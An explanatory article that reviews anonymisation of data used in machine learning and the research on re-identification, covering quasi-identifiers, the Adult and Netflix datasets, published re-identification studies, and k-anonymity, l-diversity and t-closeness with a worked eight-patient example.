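# Anonymised Data in Machine Learning: Which Privacy Guarantees Protect People from Re-identification

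## How anonymised data reach a machine learning model

Anonymisation is the processing of personal records so that they no longer relate to anyone who could be identified. Hospitals, statistical offices and companies anonymise records in order to share them, and many recipients now use them to train machine learning models, which are programs that learn from past cases to predict something about new ones. Holders also have a strong legal reason to have their data count as anonymous, because such data typically fall outside the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its Californian counterpart. According to *Anonymization*, a review of the field by Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024), the holder can therefore usually keep the data for ever, use them for any purpose and pass them to anyone, without the consent of the people they came from.

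Studies that use anonymised data make up a rising share of medical publishing, according to *A quantitative analysis of the use of anonymization in biomedical research* (Meurers, Otte and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,084 such studies from 2018 to 2022. By 2022, about half of them relied on one or more of twelve suppliers, including the American health-data companies Optum and Flatiron and publicly funded databases in Britain and Australia. Records may therefore pass through several organisations before anyone fits a model to them.

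### Eight patients, and the words for describing them

Suppose that a hospital wants to share the records of eight patients (invented here) and has already deleted their names.

| Age | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | F | asthma |
| 27 | M | diabetes |
| 29 | F | asthma |
| 31 | F | migraine |
| 46 | M | cancer |
| 49 | M | cancer |
| 52 | F | diabetes |
| 58 | M | asthma |

The names were direct identifiers, as are phone numbers, email addresses and insurance numbers, because each identifies one person by itself. Age and sex are quasi-identifiers. Neither names anybody, but combined with other attributes they help to identify a person, because the same values may appear beside a name in a public file such as an electoral roll, as Domingo-Ferrer explains in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025). The diagnosis is the sensitive attribute, the value that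 a patient would not want linked to them.

No two patients in this table are the same age, so anyone who knows that a 31-year-old acquaintance is among the eight learns that she has migraine. Which columns count as quasi-identifiers depends on what outsiders know, and the hospital has to guess that. The guess is easy for age and sex, but Gadotti and colleagues observe that there may be no way to establish in advance which of a person's supermarket purchases somebody else could know about.

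A table with one row per person is record-level data. Aggregate data are summaries across people, such as the mean age of the eight (39.5) or the number with asthma (three). The review extends the term to trained models and artificial records, since these are also computed from many people's records. Aggregate data are not necessarily anonymous. If the hospital published only counts, broken down by decade of age, sex and diagnosis, the counts would show one woman in her thirties and one case of migraine in that group, which reveals essentially what her row would.

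Pseudonymised data are record-level data with the direct identifiers removed or replaced with random codes, like the eight rows above. The GDPR still treats such data as personal, although practitioners often assume they are anonymous. According to the *De-Identification Handbook*, a practitioners' guide, the European Data Protection Board extended the term in 2025 to methods that also alter quasi-identifiers, which conflicts with how American and international standards bodies use it.

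Data holders have four basic ways to anonymise data. They can remove identifiers such as names and record numbers, or replace them with codes. They can coarsen values, so that ages 24 and 27 both become 20–29, or in the extreme case withhold them altogether. They can add noise, which changes numbers at random, so that the hospital might report four cases of asthma where there were three. They can also generate synthetic records by fitting a statistical model to the real table and drawing artificial patients from it, such as a man of 26 with asthma whom the hospital never treated.

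Coarsening is the usual way to achieve k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its quasi-identifier values with at least k−1 others. Adding carefully measured noise is the usual way to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. All four methods can reduce utility somewhat, meaning how well the data serve their intended use. Meurers and colleagues note that biomedical researchers have not widely adopted differential privacy or synthetic data. They attribute this to heavy infrastructure, complexity and doubts about the reliability of results.

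### From the hospital's files to a published model

The hospital is the data holder, which has the original records and decides what to share. Most research on the subject assumes that everyone trusts the holder with the raw data, but that any analyst who receives data from it may be an attacker. The holder gives the analysts a release, which is a dataset, or something computed from it, that they may analyse as they wish.

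A data holder can share data without handing over a file. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists as alternatives an interface that answers queries and a protected enclave where approved researchers work on the data without taking them away. With either, the holder can still refuse a request. Once a file is public, the holder cannot see what people do with it or call it back.

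Analysts then clean the data they receive, but anonymised tables are awkward to learn from. *Learning from Anonymized and Incomplete Tabular Data* (Lange, Vidanage and colleagues, 2026) studies tables in which each person chooses how much to disclose, so that one row has an age of 26, the next has 40–49 and another has a blank. Ordinary software treats the range as a new category or as a missing value. A standard method for filling gaps, which predicts each missing entry from the other columns, may then put down 25 for somebody whose record gave 30–39. The paper's own method expands a record into all the exact values that fit it and weights the copies. For example, a row with no sex recorded can become two rows, one male and one female, each counting for half. Models learned more from coarsened values than from deleted ones. Analysts who fill in data this way are guessing at detail that somebody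 removed on purpose, but the guesses draw only on the release, so whatever they get right could already be inferred from it.

Analysts also join the release to other tables, for instance matching rows by postcode to add the average income of each patient's district. An attacker can use the same operation to try to re-identify patients, matching rows to an electoral roll by postcode, age and sex. Rules about file formats or permitted software therefore cannot block the attack without also blocking the research.

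The analyst then trains a model and publishes either the model or a new dataset, such as a cleaned version or a synthetic copy, for others to build on. Lange and colleagues point out that anonymised values may appear either in training or in use: a team may train on anonymised patient records and then run the model inside a hospital that has exact values, or train on public data and serve users who blur their own answers.

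Someone can re-identify a person from the released file, the trained model, or either of them combined with outside data. The file alone can identify people if a direct identifier, such as a name in a doctor's note, was left in. Language models have generated text containing names and social security numbers from their training data. Otherwise, identifying someone requires outside data. For example, the row "31, F, migraine" can reveal a patient's diagnosis to a reader who already knows her age.

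Researchers disagree about how much a trained model adds to the risk. Domingo-Ferrer argues that releasing a model is not comparable to releasing its training data, because someone who has only the model must first mount an attack. Suppose the attack shows that a record with a neighbour's age, sex and job was in the training data. If the data covered only a sample of the population, the record may belong to someone else with the same values, and the neighbour can plausibly deny being there. This argument carries weight for surveys, but much less for a model trained only on patients with one disease, where, as Domingo-Ferrer also grants, being in the data is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

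### A real release: the Adult dataset

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* dataset (1996) is a public example of how anonymised data reach a machine learning model. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one American by age, education, occupation, marital status, race, sex and eight other features, and the task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The Adult dataset began as interviews that trained US Census Bureau staff conducted at home or by telephone in March 1994 for the Current Population Survey, which reached over 70,000 households in nearly 2,000 counties. The Bureau published a version of the answers. Barry Becker, then at the company Silicon Graphics, extracted the records of people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had an income above $100, and he and a colleague, Ronny Kohavi, donated the result to the repository. *Algorithmic Fairness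 Datasets* (2022) lists the protections against re-identification. The file has no birth dates or ZIP codes, and the Bureau capped the highest incomes at $99,999. The paper gives "Unknown" as the answer to whether anyone could identify individuals from the file. The Bureau's staff had found combinations of variables in census files that could identify respondents, and had removed those variables or added noise to them, but nobody has proved whether the remaining data could identify anyone.

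Analysts did everything described on the previous pages with Adult. They had to clean it because more than 7% of its rows have gaps, and they also joined it to another dataset. The repository lists the source only as a "1994 Census database", so in *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) matched Adult's rows, column by column, to the public survey file to identify the source. They found exact matches for 13 of 15 columns and a very close match for one more. They wanted to study how conclusions about fairness change when the $50,000 income threshold moves, so they needed incomes in dollars, which the survey file has and Adult does not. Wherever only one survey record fits a row of Adult, the same matching would let anyone recover a dollar income that Becker and Kohavi had coarsened, using another public release about the same people. It would not reveal names, because the survey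 file has none either.

By then more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness alone had used Adult, and privacy researchers use it too. Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues (2021), in *k-Anonymity in Practice*, coarsened it and three other datasets with several algorithms before training classifiers, whose performance generally fell as k rose. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) still uses it as one of four standard test datasets. Such experiments treat Adult as if it were the hospital's private original, though it has been on the open internet since 1996. From there it also reached models that have nothing to do with income prediction. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, gave the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the first rows of well-known data files and asked for the next ones. Both continued Adult word for word, as did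 four of five openly available models, probably because the opening rows of popular datasets appear in many programming notebooks online. The rows were already public, so this disclosed nothing new, but it shows that released data can spread far beyond its holder's control.

### A guarantee and a test

When Bordt and colleagues instead started from a random place in the middle of Adult, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not produce the next row. The models may still have memorised rows beyond the beginning of the file. According to the researchers, a verbatim match is definitive evidence that a model has memorised the rows, but a miss may mean only that their prompts did not extract them.

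In all privacy testing, a successful attack proves that a release leaks, but a failed one shows only that this attack didn't work with the knowledge the attacker had at the time. A guarantee, by contrast, is a property that somebody has proved about a release or the procedure that produced it. If the hospital dropped the sex column and reported ages only as "under 40" and "40 or over", each group would contain four patients. Counting the rows would then prove that nobody who knows only a patient's age and sex can narrow the search to fewer than four rows, whatever their skill or computing power.

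Companies that sell synthetic data often rely on a common privacy test, which measures how far each synthetic record lies from the nearest real record used to build the generator. The test makes the same measurement for real records that were not used to build it. The dataset passes as private if the closest 5% of synthetic records are no closer than the closest 5% of these unused real records. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) checked how well passing the test protects privacy. They used three generators and three datasets, including Adult, to produce more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, every synthetic dataset passed. They then ran membership inference, which tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the data behind a release. The attack builds a thousand generators, half with the target's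 record and half without, and learns how their output differs.

The attack scored above 0.8 for some records in datasets that had passed the distance test, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had picked those records because they were unusual and therefore exposed, so this is close to the worst case. For the Adult dataset and one of the generators, they attacked every record, and the score was 0.6 or more for 20% of them. That is modestly better than guessing, and the attacker needs similar data to practise on. But the distance test had not detected this risk, and Yao and colleagues found the attack no less effective on datasets that passed than on those that failed.

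Proofs have limits too. The four-row guarantee above covers an attacker who knows age and sex, but not one who also knows a fact that the hospital forgot to treat as a quasi-identifier. A correct proof may also guarantee very little. Gadotti and colleagues judge that most real uses of differential privacy have been too loose to rule out every attack in theory, though they may hold up well in practice. They recommend pairing formal methods with attempts to break the result. Garfinkel and colleagues advise government agencies to prefer formal methods to improvised ones wherever formal methods can do the job.

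Any release, whether a table, a model or a synthetic copy, therefore raises three questions. What privacy does it guarantee, and what is the attacker assumed to know? Does the guarantee still hold after analysts join the release to other data, train models on it and publish again? How much accuracy do those models lose because of the privacy protection?

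## What counts as re-identification

Re-identification means linking a record in a released dataset to the person it describes. Statisticians who work on confidentiality also call this identity disclosure, and distinguish it from attribute disclosure, in which an attacker learns a sensitive value about someone, such as a diagnosis. Domingo-Ferrer points out that each can happen without the other.

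In the eight-patient table, linking the 31-year-old woman to her row is identity disclosure. It is also attribute disclosure, because the row contains her diagnosis. If the hospital had deleted the diagnosis column, a reader could still pick out her row but would learn nothing sensitive from it. If the hospital instead keeps the diagnoses and coarsens the ages to decades, two rows read "40–49, M, cancer". Someone who knows that a 46-year-old colleague is in the table can't tell which of the two rows is his, but still learns that he has cancer, since both men do. This is attribute disclosure without re-identification, and counting the patients an attacker could name would not detect it.

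Machine learning researchers have added membership disclosure, which means finding out that a person's record is in the data. Discovering that a 58-year-old neighbour is one of the eight shows that he went to this hospital, which may not matter much. If the hospital had released only the records of its two cancer patients, being in the file would reveal the diagnosis. A later section covers these attacks on trained models.

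### Being unique and being named

An attacker who finds exactly one record that fits a person has not necessarily found that person's record. For example, a release may contain only one 31-year-old woman, but the population almost certainly contains others, since any sizeable town has many women of that age. The attacker re-identifies her only by attaching the correct name to her record.

If the attacker already knows that his acquaintance was among the eight, a unique match in the release is enough to identify her row. Otherwise, the row could belong to any 31-year-old woman who used the hospital. If there were 50 such women and the hospital picked one at random for the release, the chance that the row is his acquaintance's is 1 in 50.

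An attack's precision is the share of its identifications that are correct. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives a formula for the chance that a match is correct. In a population of n people who each have a probability p of fitting a description, if the target fits it, the chance that nobody else does is (1−p)^(n−1). The chance that a match is correct is (1−(1−p)^n)/(np), which is higher because an attacker with two equally good candidates still has an even chance of choosing the right one.

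Rocher and colleagues use the example of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found his unnamed hospital record using his ZIP code, birth date and sex. Rocher and colleagues estimate a 58% chance that nobody else in the state shared all three values, which gives a 77% chance that a match on them was right. If the hospital data had also listed his number of children (five), the chance would have been 99.8%. Sweeney had the right man, but those three attributes alone could not have made her sure.

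Singling out a row in the Adult dataset also doesn't necessarily reveal who the person is. Sondeck and Laurent (2025), in *Practical and ready-to-use methodology to assess the re-identification risk*, rated Adult a critical risk and reported 14 concrete cases of "individualization", in which a record singles out one person. But Adult is a sample without birth dates or ZIP codes. A row that is unique in the file may fit many people outside it, so an attacker could not necessarily name any of the 14.

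### Birth date, sex and ZIP code

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) were likely to be the only person with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. She studied these three attributes because many hospital datasets included them, as did the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which she had bought for twenty dollars and which also gave each voter's name and address.

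Sweeney's 87% is an estimate, not a count of unique people. The 1990 census tables she used give the number of residents in each ZIP code by age band, but not their birthdays, so she compared each number with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24, there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If a ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer residents in that band, she counted all of them as likely to be unique. Otherwise, she counted none.

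This rule counts too many people as unique near the threshold. If 4,380 people's birthdays fall at random across 4,380 combinations, only about 37% of those people have a combination to themselves. In more crowded ZIP codes the rule counts too few, because some residents would still be unique.

In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) instead calculated the share of people who would have a birth date to themselves if births were spread evenly through the year, which was 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not definitely explain why this differed from Sweeney's figure, but suspected that the 1990 tables gave ages too coarsely. Sweeney's threshold rule probably accounts for much of the difference.

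Either way, most Americans were unique on three attributes. Golle's breakdown for 2000 is more useful to a data holder, since it shows how quickly the problem shrinks when the attributes get coarser:

| Detail of birth date | Unique by ZIP code, sex and birth date | Unique by county, sex and birth date |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Year and month | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

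The typical person under 50 is one of about 200 people with the same ZIP code, sex and year of birth. But people who aren't unique may still have little protection. In the population as a whole, 43.6% of people share their county, sex and full birth date with at most four others.

To name anyone, an attacker also needs a list with names on it. Sweeney tried this kind of matching on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers make their health and DNA profiles public. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 volunteers had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and that Sweeney's team put names to 241 of them (42%). The project confirmed that 97% of those names were right, allowing for nicknames. *How unique am I?*, from Sweeney's Data Privacy Lab, gives a range of 84–97% for the share of correct names.

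### Eight film ratings

A data holder can coarsen three demographic columns, but it is much harder to know what to coarsen in a record of everything someone watched. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed customers' identifying details but kept the ratings and their dates. The file included only about an eighth of its subscribers, and Netflix told the public that people probably couldn't reliably find even their own records.

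In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) simulated an attacker trying to re-identify subscribers in a file of film ratings. They drew a subscriber from the file and gave their algorithm a few of that person's ratings and dates, with errors added. The algorithm scored every record by how well it matched these clues, giving extra weight to films that few people had rated. It reported a match only if the best score exceeded the second best by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores.

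Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days off. Two ratings were enough for 68% of records if the dates were right to within three days. Without any dates, the attack still singled out 84% of records using ratings for eight films outside the 500 most popular, six of which were correct.

An attacker needs so little information because, for most subscribers, nobody else in the file had a similar list of films, even ignoring scores and dates. Any film could therefore serve as a quasi-identifier if the attacker heard that the subscriber had watched it, perhaps in a chat with a colleague.

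The sampling might still have protected people, because the target's record could be missing from the file and the best match could belong to a stranger. To check, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the attack again. In most cases the algorithm correctly reported no match.

All these percentages are for finding a record with clues taken from the record itself. For a real attack, the researchers took a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a public site where people rate films, often under their own names. They kept the number small because the site's terms restricted automated collection. Two users matched. Their records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runners-up, while for nearly all the other users the lead was no more than 2. One matched record contained ratings of political and religious films that the user had not posted publicly,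 and from these the researchers could guess the user's views. Leads that large are very unlikely to be coincidence, but nobody could check the two names. The attack did show that someone with a handful of clues about a subscriber in the file could usually find that subscriber's record.

### From a sample to everyone

Data holders often defend a release by arguing that it covers only a sample, so a matching record might belong to someone else. Rocher and colleagues imagine an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer whose employee has disclosed having breast cancer finds exactly one record with that diagnosis and the employee's birth date, ZIP code and sex. The record also mentions a failed treatment. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of its 99,000 other customers.

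The strength of that reply depends on how rare the combination is in California, which the sample does not show directly. Rocher and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to samples. The model captures how common each value is and how pairs of attributes are related, then estimates the probability that a given combination belongs to only one person in the full population. They tested it on 210 populations whose share of unique people they already knew, built from census and survey data including Adult. When fitted to only 1% of a population, the model estimated that share with an average error of about 4 percentage points.

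They then applied the model to Massachusetts and estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of its residents unique. This is their best-known result. The figure is a model's estimate of uniqueness. The researchers did not identify 99.98% of any population, and an attacker would have to know all 15 values about the target, in the same form as the file gives them. The paper's abstract extends the figure to Americans in general, who "would be correctly re-identified" in any dataset with 15 such attributes. The university's press release, Brogan's *Anonymising personal data 'not enough to protect privacy', shows new study*, goes further and states that 99.98% of Americans "were correctly re-identified".

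The same three researchers later asked how success in a small test carries over to a large population. They define correctness as the share of people whom a technique matches to the right record. If the hospital grouped ages by decade, the eight patients would fall into six groups by age and sex. Four patients would be alone in their group, and the other four would be in pairs, each with a 50% chance of a correct match, so correctness would be 75%. Correctness falls as the number of candidates grows, because more people share the same description.

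Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, 2025) found that two numbers are enough to predict how fast the accuracy of an identification technique falls as the number of candidates grows. One is the entropy, the average amount of information in what the attacker knows. The other measures how many people have rare descriptions. For example, a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000 should identify only about 21% among 10,000.

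Entropy alone is a poor guide. The popular rule of thumb that 33 bits of information can identify anyone on Earth (2^33 is more than the world's population) works only if every description is equally common. Across 400 datasets, estimates from entropy alone were typically wrong by about 19 points, compared with 1.7 points for estimates from both numbers.

The researchers tested the law on 476 measured curves. When they predicted correctness for a population ten times larger than the test, the typical error was 5.1 points for exact matching on attributes and 10.2 for matching by machine learning. At a hundred times larger, the errors grew to 12.2 and 18.3 points, so a small pilot gives only a rough forecast for a whole country.

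Identification techniques that perform similarly in a small test can perform very differently with more candidates. Recognising people by their writing style works about as well as face recognition among 100 candidates, but its accuracy drops quickly beyond 100 to 1,000. Extrapolated to all 7.5 billion people, face recognition from one photograph would still identify the right person 62% of the time. Using three months of location data, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) found that the risk of re-identification also falls only slowly as the dataset grows.

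A low forecast does not show that a dataset is safe to release. Even if correctness is 5% on average, some people may still be fully identifiable, and the average does not show which people.

### How often attackers get the name right

Sceptics argue that these results show little about actual danger, because attackers who try to name people in properly treated data mostly fail. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* collects attempts in which someone checked the names afterwards. In one, researchers matched 15,000 hospital admission records to a marketing file of 30,000. The hospital records met Safe Harbor, an American standard that requires removing names, most detail about dates and places, and other identifying information. The researchers suspected 20 matches, of which 2 were right, so they identified 2 patients out of 15,000. For the UK Labour Force Survey,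 6 of 50 suspected matches were right when the attackers used information from the web, and 14 of 50 when they used commercial data.

Published success rates are much higher than this. *Review of Commissioned Re-identification Attacks* cites an average of about 26% across fourteen attacks published up to 2011, and 34% for those on health data. But most of the fourteen used data that had not been de-identified to an existing standard. The Personal Genome Project profiles also fell short of such a standard, since they showed full birth dates and ZIP codes. In *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, called Sweeney's work important but not an indictment of de-identification.

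Some headline re-identification results don't involve naming anyone. In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, an algorithm "reidentified" 94.9% of adults in an American health survey by matching their activity on some days to their activity on other days. All the data came from the same survey, so no outsider learned a name, and the rate fell to 32.0% when the only demographic data were age and sex. There is also little evidence on health data. *De-anonymization of health data* (Aguelal and Palmieri, 2025) started from 1,170 papers and found 17 that tested attacks empirically.

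A precision of 10% protects people only if the attacker can't tell the correct matches from the wrong ones. The sceptics are right about the headline numbers, and that a stranger who tries to put names to a well-coarsened table will mostly be wrong, but a model that Rocher and colleagues built in 2019 can help an attacker pick out the correct matches. They fitted it to 1% of an American census population. Of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, only about 5% shared their values with someone else. An attacker who kept only the matches to those records would usually be right about them. Releasing only a sample therefore protects people with common values far better than people with unusual ones.

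Rocher and colleagues list several real cases of re-identification, including journalists who found politicians in the supposedly anonymous browsing histories of 3 million Germans, and researchers who re-identified people in medical records that the Australian Department of Health had released six weeks earlier. Known cases are probably an undercount, since someone who re-identifies people for blackmail has no reason to publish. A wrong match can also cause harm, because the employer in the insurance example may act on the record even if it belongs to someone else.

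Much of the disagreement is about which releases people have in mind. Sceptics tend to cite tables with a few coarse columns, where precision was 10%, while their opponents cite full birth dates, film histories and location traces, where precision can be above 90%. The formula for a correct match predicts both figures.

### Smoking and cancer

Suppose a study of 10,000 people shows that smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads it and raises the premium of Anna, a smoker who took no part in the study. The insurer has used the study's released findings to infer something about Anna's health, and she is worse off. This closely resembles attribute disclosure, but if it counts as a privacy breach, so does every useful medical study, because such studies aim to learn things that hold for people outside them.

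The two differ in whether the inference would have worked as well without the person's record. For Anna it would, since she had no record in the study. It would also work for a smoker who did take part. Without her, the finding would rest on 9,999 people and the insurer would draw the same conclusion, so the harm does not come from her data, whether or not the premium is fair.

By contrast, the inference about the 31-year-old in the hospital's table depended on her record. If the hospital left out her row, nothing in the table would connect a woman of her age with migraine, so the release breached her privacy. Narayanan and Shmatikov's deletion experiment was in effect the same test. Their attack found a subscriber's viewing history when the record was in the file and usually found nothing when it was not. Membership disclosure is always a breach by this test, because there is no membership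 to discover once the record is removed.

The two men in their forties are a harder case. Without the 46-year-old, the table still shows one man in his forties, who has cancer. A reader who guessed from this that the 46-year-old has cancer would be right, but only by luck, since one patient's diagnosis is very weak evidence about another's. The test therefore has to be how reliable the inference would be without the record, not whether a particular guess is correct. Whether an inference can be made "as well" without the record is also a matter of degree, which differential privacy (covered in its own section) quantifies.

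The test considers one person's record at a time, which can give uncomfortable results for families. If a release shows that four siblings carry an inherited disease, a reader can infer much about the fifth, whether or not the fifth is in the file. Under the test, the fifth sibling's own record did no harm, though the fifth may still object to the release of the other four records.

Researchers have built attacks that infer facts about a whole dataset from a model trained on it, for instance that the training images mainly showed white men. Domingo-Ferrer considers these attacks a minor privacy risk, because a general property of a dataset hardly reveals anything about one individual. The exception he gives is a phone that trains a model on its owner's health measurements. There the general property is a fact about one person, and it could not be inferred without that person's measurements.

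## k-anonymity and the rules built on it

An attacker who knows a patient's age and sex cannot pick out her record if several other records have the same age and sex. In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney based k-anonymity on this observation. The data holder chooses k, the minimum number of records that must share each such combination of values, often 5.

Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, defines k-anonymity exactly. A released table Y is k-anonymous with respect to a set Q of quasi-identifiers if, for every record y in Y, at least k records (including y itself) have the same values as y on every attribute in Q, where k is 2 or more. Y must also be a coarser version of the original table, so a data holder can't comply by inventing identical rows.

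In a k-anonymous table, records with the same quasi-identifier values form a group of at least k rows. Someone who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers therefore has at most a 1/k chance of choosing the right row. The definition places no condition on the sensitive attribute or on how the data holder forms the groups. Most of the attacks in this section exploit one of those two omissions.

### Grouping the eight patients

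The eight patients all have different ages, so the hospital has to coarsen their table to make it even 2-anonymous. Finding the coarsening that loses the least detail is computationally hard, so software usually relies on shortcuts. One of the best known is Mondrian, an algorithm from 2006. Slijepčević and colleagues compared four algorithms and found Mondrian the best for preparing data to train classifiers. It starts with all the records in one group, takes the quasi-identifier with the widest range of values and cuts the group in two at the median. It repeats this within each half until any further cut would leave a group with fewer than k records.

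With k = 2, the first cut is on age and separates the four patients aged 24 to 31 from the four aged 46 to 58. The next cuts, between 27 and 29 and between 49 and 52, leave four groups of two. The algorithm can't cut by sex at this stage because that would leave one man alone in the younger half and one woman alone in the older half. The hospital replaces each age with its group's range, blurs sex in groups that contain both men and women, and shuffles the rows within each group.

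| Age | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 24–27 | F or M | diabetes |
| 24–27 | F or M | asthma |
| 29–31 | F | asthma |
| 29–31 | F | migraine |
| 46–49 | M | cancer |
| 46–49 | M | cancer |
| 52–58 | F or M | asthma |
| 52–58 | F or M | diabetes |

Someone with an electoral roll who looks for the 31-year-old woman now finds two rows and can't tell whether she has asthma or migraine.

Mondrian gave each group its own age range here, an approach called local recoding. Under global recoding, every record gets the same level of detail. If the hospital grouped all ages by decade, the 31-year-old would be the only patient in her thirties, so it would have to use wider bands for all eight patients or delete her row. Local recoding therefore usually keeps more detail, but it also gives an attacker more information to use, as the attack on the ARX software below shows.

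### Two men with cancer

Mondrian groups the two men in their forties, as coarsening to decades did, so a colleague who knows one of them is in the table still learns that he has cancer. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues (2007) showed that k-anonymous tables leak this way whenever a group's sensitive values lack variety. This is now called the homogeneity attack. Raising k makes such groups less likely but does not rule them out, since even a hundred patients can share a diagnosis.

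Mondrian never uses the diagnoses, so the problem arose by chance. If its first cut had been by sex, the two men with cancer would have landed in different groups, but the women aged 24 and 29 would have formed a group in which both have asthma.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a remedy, l-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In the simplest reading, this means l different values. A stricter reading lets no value make up more than 1/l of the group. If the hospital adds 2-diversity to Mondrian, the algorithm can no longer split the older half, because everyone in one of the resulting groups would have cancer. The four patients aged 46 to 58 stay together, and two of them have cancer, one has diabetes and one has asthma. A reader who knows the 46-year-old now puts his chance of having cancer at 50%.

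That is still twice the rate in the whole table, where two of eight patients have cancer. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, give a more extreme case, in which 1% of the people in a file have a disease. A group that is half positive and half negative is ideal under 2-diversity, yet it raises the estimated chance that each member has the disease from 1% to 50%. They add that l-diversity also ignores how similar the values are. Four different salaries all close to €30,000 satisfy 4-diversity, but they reveal more than three salaries that are far apart.

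A later rule, t-closeness, addresses both problems by requiring the distribution of the sensitive attribute in every group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole table. The usual measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest amount of probability that has to move, weighted by how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For diagnoses, which have no natural order, this is half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares. Overall, 3/8 of the patients have asthma, 2/8 diabetes, 2/8 cancer and 1/8 migraine. The all-cancer group is at a distance of 0.75, and the group aged 46 to 58 is at 0.25. The 2-diverse pair aged 29 to 31 is at 0.5, since half of that pair has migraine, compared with an eighth of all patients.

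| Rule added to Mondrian (k = 2) | Age groups | Reader's estimate that the 46-year-old has cancer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24–27, 29–31, 46–49, 52–58 | 100% |
| 2-diversity | 24–27, 29–31, 46–58 | 50% |
| t-closeness, t = 0.25 | 24–31, 46–58 | 50% |
| t-closeness, t below 0.25 | 24–58 | 25% |

Setting t to 0.25 protects the 31-year-old better, because the estimate that she has migraine falls from 50% to 25%, but it doesn't protect the man with cancer any further. The estimate that he has cancer falls to the overall rate only when all eight people are in a single group. That table no longer shows any relationship between age and diagnosis, which a researcher may have wanted the data to study.

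A loose t guarantees little. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, tested t-closeness on data with a yes-or-no sensitive attribute, using values of t from 0.45 to 0.55. At t = 0.5, three quarters of a group could have the attribute when only a quarter of the whole file does. t-closeness also cannot help when the overall distribution is itself revealing. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez point out that if every patient in the file has the same disease, the data disclose it even at t = 0.

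All these calculations assume that the holder listed the quasi-identifiers correctly, that the attacker knows nothing else about the people in the table, and that the algorithm's choices leak nothing. Researchers have published attacks on each assumption.

### Students who failed a course

In 2014 Harvard and MIT released the records of 476,532 students who had taken courses on edX, their online learning platform. Experts prepared the file under American student-privacy law and made it 5-anonymous for each of 17 sets of quasi-identifiers separately. One set was the list of courses a student had enrolled in. Each of the other 16 covered one course and combined gender, year of birth, country, enrolment in that course and the number of forum posts there.

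They did not protect the combination of all these sets. Cohen found that 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique on that combination. Many had left out their gender or year of birth, so some of those matches would be ambiguous, but 9,125 students were unique even when every blank was treated as matching any value.

An attacker does not need all of those attributes. A job applicant's CV typically shows gender, approximate age, location, education and any edX certificates. Among the 16,224 students in the file who had earned a certificate, about a third had a unique combination of those details. The file also listed courses that students had started but failed to finish, which CVs usually omit.

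To try this attack, Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's subscription to LinkedIn's recruitment service and searched for 135 students with especially distinctive records. He matched three of them, all of whom had failed to complete a course. His ethics board did not allow him to contact them, so he could not confirm the matches, but he estimated his confidence in them at 90–95%. As in the earlier attacks on unusual records, the few matches were probably right. After Cohen reported the problem, Harvard and MIT replaced the file with a heavily redacted one.

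The case counters a common defence of k-anonymity, that attacks succeed only on data prepared incompetently. It doesn't show that the 1/k bound is wrong, because the experts never claimed 5-anonymity for the combined attributes. Cohen objects that the experts considered each attribute potentially public but gave no reason for treating the combination differently.

### Why many columns defeat the method

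One likely reason for protecting each set separately is that protecting the combination would have ruined the data. Charu Aggarwal's 2005 paper *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality* makes the general argument. As a table gains columns, its records become less alike, until a record's nearest neighbour is almost as different from it as a randomly chosen record. Grouping k records then means replacing their values with ranges that cover most of every column.

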